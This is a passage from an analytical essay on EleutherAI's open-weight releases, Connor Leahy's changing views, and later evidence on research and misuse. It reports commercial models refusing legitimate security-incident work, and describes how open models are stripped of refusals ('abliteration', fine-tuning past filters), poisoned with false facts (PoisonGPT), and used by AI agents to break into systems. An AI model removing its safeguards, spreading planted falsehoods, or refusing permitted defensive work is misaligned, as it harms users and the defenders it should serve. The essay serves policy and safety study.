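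Leahy still supported the norm of restraint. In the 2022 podcast he said that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous AI system, and that he wanted them to be able to withhold it. He thought current language models were different and compared them to electricity, which people had also once feared. He put nuclear weapons in a separate class. But in 2019 he had accepted the argument that researchers should practise restraint on systems that might well be harmless. By that standard, his belief that GPT-J was fairly safe was not enough to justify releasing it.

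### Deciding case by case

Leahy answers the charge of inconsistency by saying that EleutherAI never believed in releasing everything. In the essay, the group says it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what it might do. Such a model would be about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so this exception shows that EleutherAI accepted some limit but gives no guidance on models between those sizes.

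Leahy later gave a more useful limit, saying that EleutherAI would not release anything that advanced the frontier of what AI could do. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B meet this test because companies already had stronger models. But both models improved on what people without a company's resources could download, and those are the people whose opportunities for misuse depend on a release.

He also said that EleutherAI had found at least two advances before anyone else and kept them secret. One was chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer and often improves its reasoning. EleutherAI later published the idea. If Leahy's own account is accurate, the group did withhold findings it thought dangerous.

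When developers decide case by case, each relies on its own judgement, which leads to the unilateralist's curse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that developers still had no commonly adopted standards for when to release advanced models openly. It proposed tiers of openness that depend on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. EleutherAI's policy did not set a test that a model had to pass or name an outsider who could object.

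A group also has to be able to stop a project once it has started. In an online discussion in 2022, one of EleutherAI's defenders asked what choice its leaders had once the project was "already somewhat on the rails". The defender argued that they could hardly delete the server or tell people who had worked for months that the model would stay private. A critic replied that this was a good description of how people drift into creating catastrophic risks.

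The critic had a point, and the agreement with CoreWeave strengthens it, because the agreement committed EleutherAI to publishing before the group could test what it had built. In 2019 Leahy could reverse his decision in a week because he had made no such agreement and had no colleagues to disappoint.

The same defender tried to estimate EleutherAI's effects in units of the harm done by the GPT-3 paper. He put the effect of publishing GPT-J between −0.4 and +0.2, and the effect of getting machine learning researchers interested in safety between +0.2 and +1. These are guesses, but even a sympathetic observer attributed most of the benefit to the community rather than the released weights.

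In the 2022 interview, Leahy said, "It may have been a mistake to release GPT-J," though he did not think it was. He pointed out that interpretability researchers had used the models and that he had learned a great deal from making them.

### Conjecture's opposite default

Leahy made secrecy the default at Conjecture, a policy he compared to wearing a seatbelt. The company would not normally publish its models, but Leahy expected it to publish most of its interpretability research. He thought that work meant to make a model safer could unexpectedly make it much more powerful, and that nobody could take back a published idea.

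He also wanted staff to be able to argue for secrecy without losing standing. He had heard that safety researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, met strong resistance when they opposed publishing the Chinchilla paper, which showed how to train language models more efficiently. The same concern had persuaded him in 2019, but he was now applying it inside one company, where a manager can enforce such a norm.

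The Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) introduced Leahy as having moved from EleutherAI's open-source approach to a closed one at Conjecture. The same year, he denied in an online comment that Conjecture marked a deep shift in his beliefs about open source. Conjecture had earlier called the policy "a bit of change", mainly towards being more deliberate about what to publish. The two statements are compatible, because a person can hold the same beliefs about the risks and still get different results by changing the default. EleutherAI's volunteers generally expected to publish, whereas Conjecture's staff needed a reason to.

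### Later reasons for and against openness

EleutherAI stayed committed to openness after Leahy left, but its reasons changed. In her Senate statement, Biderman wrote that the founders had thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was stifling innovation and research into the model's abilities, limitations and biases. She asked for public money for computing and for clearer copyright law, and warned that American universities were falling behind those of France and China. She did not repeat the claim that most of the damage was already done.

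On safety, Biderman argued that keeping models closed hides their dangers. She said that the filters on commercial models are easy to get around and make the models look safer than they are, and that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test them. This is a good objection to relying on an API alone, but it does not show that a model becomes safer once anyone can remove its filters. Several of the benefits she described also come from publishing the training data. Because EleutherAI released its training text as well as its weights, outsiders can check whether one of its models has copied a passage.

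Leahy's public arguments moved towards restriction. In a 2024 episode of the Future of Life Institute podcast, *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, he said that no private corporation should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He was especially harsh on developers who say they must build it because others will do so anyway. In 2021, EleutherAI had used a similar argument about copying to excuse a release, saying that others could build the same thing. EleutherAI was releasing models weaker than ones that already existed, whereas the companies are racing to build something new. But Leahy no longer accepted that a race excuses those who join it.

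A contributor to the online discussion *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* understood Leahy to believe that AGI is close and mainly needs better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. If so, open weights would bring AGI closer by letting many more people experiment. This account is second-hand and hedged, but it describes a risk that is missing from the 2021 essay.

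By 2026 Leahy was US director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he again used electricity and nuclear weapons to explain that he opposed only one class of AI. He recalled his shock at GPT-2 in 2019 but did not discuss GPT-J or open weights.

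One of his arguments there is still relevant to them. The US government had recently forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Fable temporarily because users could get around its safeguards. Critics of the order replied that every model has this flaw and nobody knows how to fix it. Leahy answered that this made the models more dangerous and was a reason to keep them off the market. The flaw is worse in a model with open weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model. Leahy also said that a dangerous threshold exists but nobody knows where it is, so developers should stop or go very slowly until they find out.

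## The record: research, copying and misuse after the releases

In its 2021 essay, EleutherAI predicted that researchers would use the weights for safety work, that other developers would build similar models anyway, and that restrictions would stop few dangerous people. Five years later, there is good evidence on the research and fair evidence on the copying. The evidence on misuse is much weaker, because nobody can watch what people do with a model on their own computers.

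### Editing facts inside GPT-J

When Leahy defended the release of GPT-J, one of his examples was research from David Bau's group at Northeastern University on how a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of a model that recalls, for instance, that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They then rewrote that part to see if the model's answer changed.

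Models of this type pass text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which works on one word at a time. The researchers ran each prompt three times. On the first run they recorded the model's internal numbers. On the second they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the answer. On the third they kept the noise but restored a few of the recorded numbers, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Restoring the numbers from the feed-forward parts of the middle layers had a large effect at the last word of the subject's name.

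The researchers treated a matrix of weights W in one such layer as a lookup table. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, and multiplying it by W gives another list, v, which carries what the model knows about that subject. To plant a new fact, they calculated the output v* that would produce the new answer for the subject k*, and replaced W with:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

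Multiplying Ŵ by k* now gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes the inputs the layer usually receives, and using it limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. An ordinary API would not have allowed any of these steps.

The group tested the method on false statements, so that a model could not pass by giving an answer it had already learned. An edit had to make the model give the false answer a higher probability than the true one, hold when the question was reworded, and leave the answers for similar subjects unchanged. The group's next paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), spread the changes over six layers of GPT-J and inserted 10,000 false facts at once. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each test.

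| Test | GPT-J, unedited | GPT-J, one edit at a time | GPT-J, 10,000 edits | GPT-NeoX-20B, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the new answer | 16.3 | 99.9 | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| Prefers it when reworded | 18.6 | 99.1 | 88.6 | 82.2 |
| Keeps the true answer for similar subjects | 83.0 | 78.9 | 73.7 | 70.8 |

The 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about seven and a half hours, and the GPT-J experiments fitted on a single workstation GPU. This supports EleutherAI's claim that published weights would help researchers with small budgets.

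Other researchers could also check the work on the same model. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found that where a fact seemed to be stored barely predicted where an edit would work. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. The editing method works, but its success is therefore poor evidence that the group had found where the model stores a fact. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that editing GPT-J one fact after another increasingly disturbed other facts.

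It is less clear that the research needed EleutherAI's models in particular. Meng and colleagues did most of the original tracing on GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's full GPT-2, so they would probably have made the main discovery without GPT-J. EleutherAI's models let them show that the method still worked at four and thirteen times the size, which is useful but a smaller contribution than the one promised in the 2021 essay.

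### Pythia and Deep Ignorance

EleutherAI's later releases were better suited to research. The Pythia models of 2023 range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on their text in the same order. EleutherAI published this order along with copies of each model saved throughout training. These let researchers study when a model learned something and what text it had just been trained on, which would not have been possible with the final weights alone.

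The most direct safety result came in 2025, from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, so anyone can recover it from an open-weight model by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards generally failed within a few hundred training steps. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place.

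Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats and flagged any with at least two of them. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then judged whether each flagged document was really about the unwanted subject. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the main training text. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, using Pythia's design, some on filtered text and others on the full text.

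The team tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general abilities.

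The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted far better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid a leading added safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

This is a real advance, but 10,000 steps is not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra expense. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the research dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, for example from a web search. A second safeguard helped with this, but no defence the team tested withstood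 fine-tuning and supplied documents together. The models were also weak for their size, and the questions measured knowledge of related biology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

Filtering appears to work for detailed knowledge but to work poorly for general tendencies such as producing abuse. Its success may also depend on how well the developer does it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study in which filtering did not work on OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss.

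*Deep Ignorance* also supports the 2021 releases less than it first seems to. The team had to train new models from scratch, so GPT-J's weights would not have helped. They needed an organisation that knew how to train models and had the hardware, some of it donated by CoreWeave. EleutherAI had gained both through its earlier projects, but it could have gained the skills without publishing the models.

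### What EleutherAI's totals measure

EleutherAI reports that people have downloaded its models more than 100 million times and that its research has led to over 200 papers. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that its early models GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were each the largest public English model of their type when they came out, not counting an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM that performed worse than much smaller models.

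Neither total measures safety. A download may come from a student running an experiment, a company building a chatbot or a server fetching the same file again. The papers cover mathematics and protein structure as well as safety, and a count gives a minor paper the same weight as *Deep Ignorance*. A better measure would be how many safety methods developers now use that they would not have had without these models, but nobody has counted them. EleutherAI itself was also slow to produce the promised research. More than a year after the essay, Phang and colleagues described the group's interpretability work as still unpublished.

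### How fast others copied GPT-3

The essay cited six systems as evidence that well-funded groups were acquiring the same abilities as OpenAI, which had published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020.

| System | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Weights public by mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | No |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | No |
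| Switch Transformer | Google | January 2021 | Up to 1.6 trillion | No |
| PanGu-α | Huawei | April 2021 | 200 billion | Smaller versions only |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | No |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | No |

Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG came out before the GPT-3 paper, so they cannot be copies of it. Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so their parameter counts overstate their size relative to GPT-3. The first system on the list with a similar size and design is PanGu-α, which Huawei announced eleven months after the paper. By this measure, the OpenAI estimate that EleutherAI had cited, of a lead of about six months at best, was too short. Announcement dates are an imperfect guide, since a company may finish a model long before announcing it.

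EleutherAI was still broadly right about rich organisations. Within about a year, companies in China and South Korea had models of GPT-3's size. But these companies kept the full weights to themselves, so people who could not train a model gained little. Meta did not offer researchers the weights of OPT-175B, its model of GPT-3's size, until May 2022. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-3's weights kept a model of that size from most of the public for about two years, although the essay had called such attempts futile.

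Ben Cottier, who studied how models like GPT-3 spread, estimated that if OpenAI had also published its training code, GPT-NeoX-20B would have arrived two months earlier (with a 90 per cent interval of one to six months) and OPT-175B two weeks earlier (one to six weeks). He reasoned mainly from how long each team had worked on its code, so these are informed guesses. EleutherAI's volunteers were also working part-time, which lengthens their delay. Still, the difference is what you would expect if secrecy slows small groups more than large companies. That counts against the essay, because it suggests that withholding does have some effect on the very people who lack resources.

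But Cottier doubted that published weights had done much to speed up the leading developers, who by then had better models of their own. This supports Leahy's view that releasing a model that is behind the frontier does little to advance the frontier.

In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy put the cost of training a model to match GPT-2 at about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. Almost anyone who can program could now do what Leahy attempted. But the price took nearly seven years to fall that far, and misuse of a new model could do a great deal of damage in that time.

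The delay is now much shorter for the strongest models. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates that the best open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI's six-month figure, which was too short for GPT-3, is at the lower end of that range.

This, too, is evidence about well-funded developers. Fraudsters and small extremist groups have access to such models only because the companies that caught up chose to publish the weights.

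### What people built on GPT-J

People soon used GPT-J in ways EleutherAI would not have wanted. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned it on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is known for racist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan and had it post on the board thousands of times. He also put the weights on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, reported that people had downloaded the model over a thousand times before Hugging Face blocked it.

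Two more cases followed in July 2023. The security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool advertised to criminals and reportedly built on GPT-J. SlashNext asked it for an email pressuring an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive. The French company Mithril Security made PoisonGPT as a warning. It used the fact-editing method from Bau's group to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded the altered model under a name that looked like EleutherAI's. Meng and colleagues, who developed the method, had warned that people could use it to insert false information.

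None of these cases produced evidence of an identified victim or a measured loss. GPT-4chan reached real people, but on a board already full of similar posts. SlashNext tested a criminal product but did not trace any fraud to it, and PoisonGPT was a demonstration. The cases show that altering GPT-J was cheap and that some people wanted to do it. The lack of documented victims or losses is weak evidence that the harm was small, because nobody can tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, and EleutherAI had no logs to check.

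### Models without safeguards

Unlike GPT-J, many later open-weight models are trained to refuse some requests, but removing that training has become easy. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, described a method called "abliteration", which changes a model's weights so that it stops refusing. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories, including models altered in other ways. It tested 20 of the altered models and found them much more willing than unaltered models to help with requests such as election disinformation and criminal instructions. The unaltered models complied with 19.2 per cent of these requests on average.

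These counts are of files, many of which may be near-duplicates that few people use. Some users want a model without refusals so they can write fiction or do security work. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run their services on uncensored models.

The clearest harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This shows that open weights can cause serious harm well before a model poses the catastrophic danger that EleutherAI's essay took most seriously. It does not refute the essay's forecast, which was only about language models.

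Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing such risks. They compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. When an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because the model's weights were public and were being downloaded over 3 million times a month. They call for research on measures such as giving people partial access before full release, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

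### An open-weight model used for defence

In July 2026 Hugging Face provided the best example so far of open weights helping a defender. AI agents had broken into its systems, and staff needed to reconstruct the attack from logs of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, without sending stolen passwords and other sensitive data outside the company.

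Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work. The intruders were running on closed OpenAI models, including one that OpenAI had not yet released, while an open model helped with the defence.

This is good support for EleutherAI's argument that defenders need access, though it is a single incident. A closed provider could also solve much of the problem by giving verified security teams a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

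### An attempt to add it all up

Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy in 2022 and defended EleutherAI in the online discussion that followed, scored eight of EleutherAI's effects on a scale where the harm of the GPT-3 paper was −1. He gave each effect a range that he thought 80 per cent likely to contain the true value. The low ends added up to −1 and the high ends to 3.275, so he judged that EleutherAI had plausibly done more good than harm.

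Trazzi acknowledged that ranges do not add up this way. If the eight effects were independent and roughly bell-shaped, his numbers would give an entirely positive range of about 0.3 to 2.0. But the effects are not independent. Three of the benefits he counted separately overlap heavily: making machine learning researchers more interested in safety, the career changes of EleutherAI's core members, and the creation of a place to discuss safety.

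The total also depends on which effects one credits to the releases. Four of the eight concern people EleutherAI influenced or brought together. Without those four, the total is entirely negative, from −1.9 to −0.025. Some of those people probably came because EleutherAI was building models in public, so leaving them all out would be unfair, but nobody knows how many would have come anyway. Trazzi scored only the effect on making AI safe, so he left out fraud and propaganda. His unit is also uncertain, because it is the harm of the GPT-3 paper, which nobody has measured.
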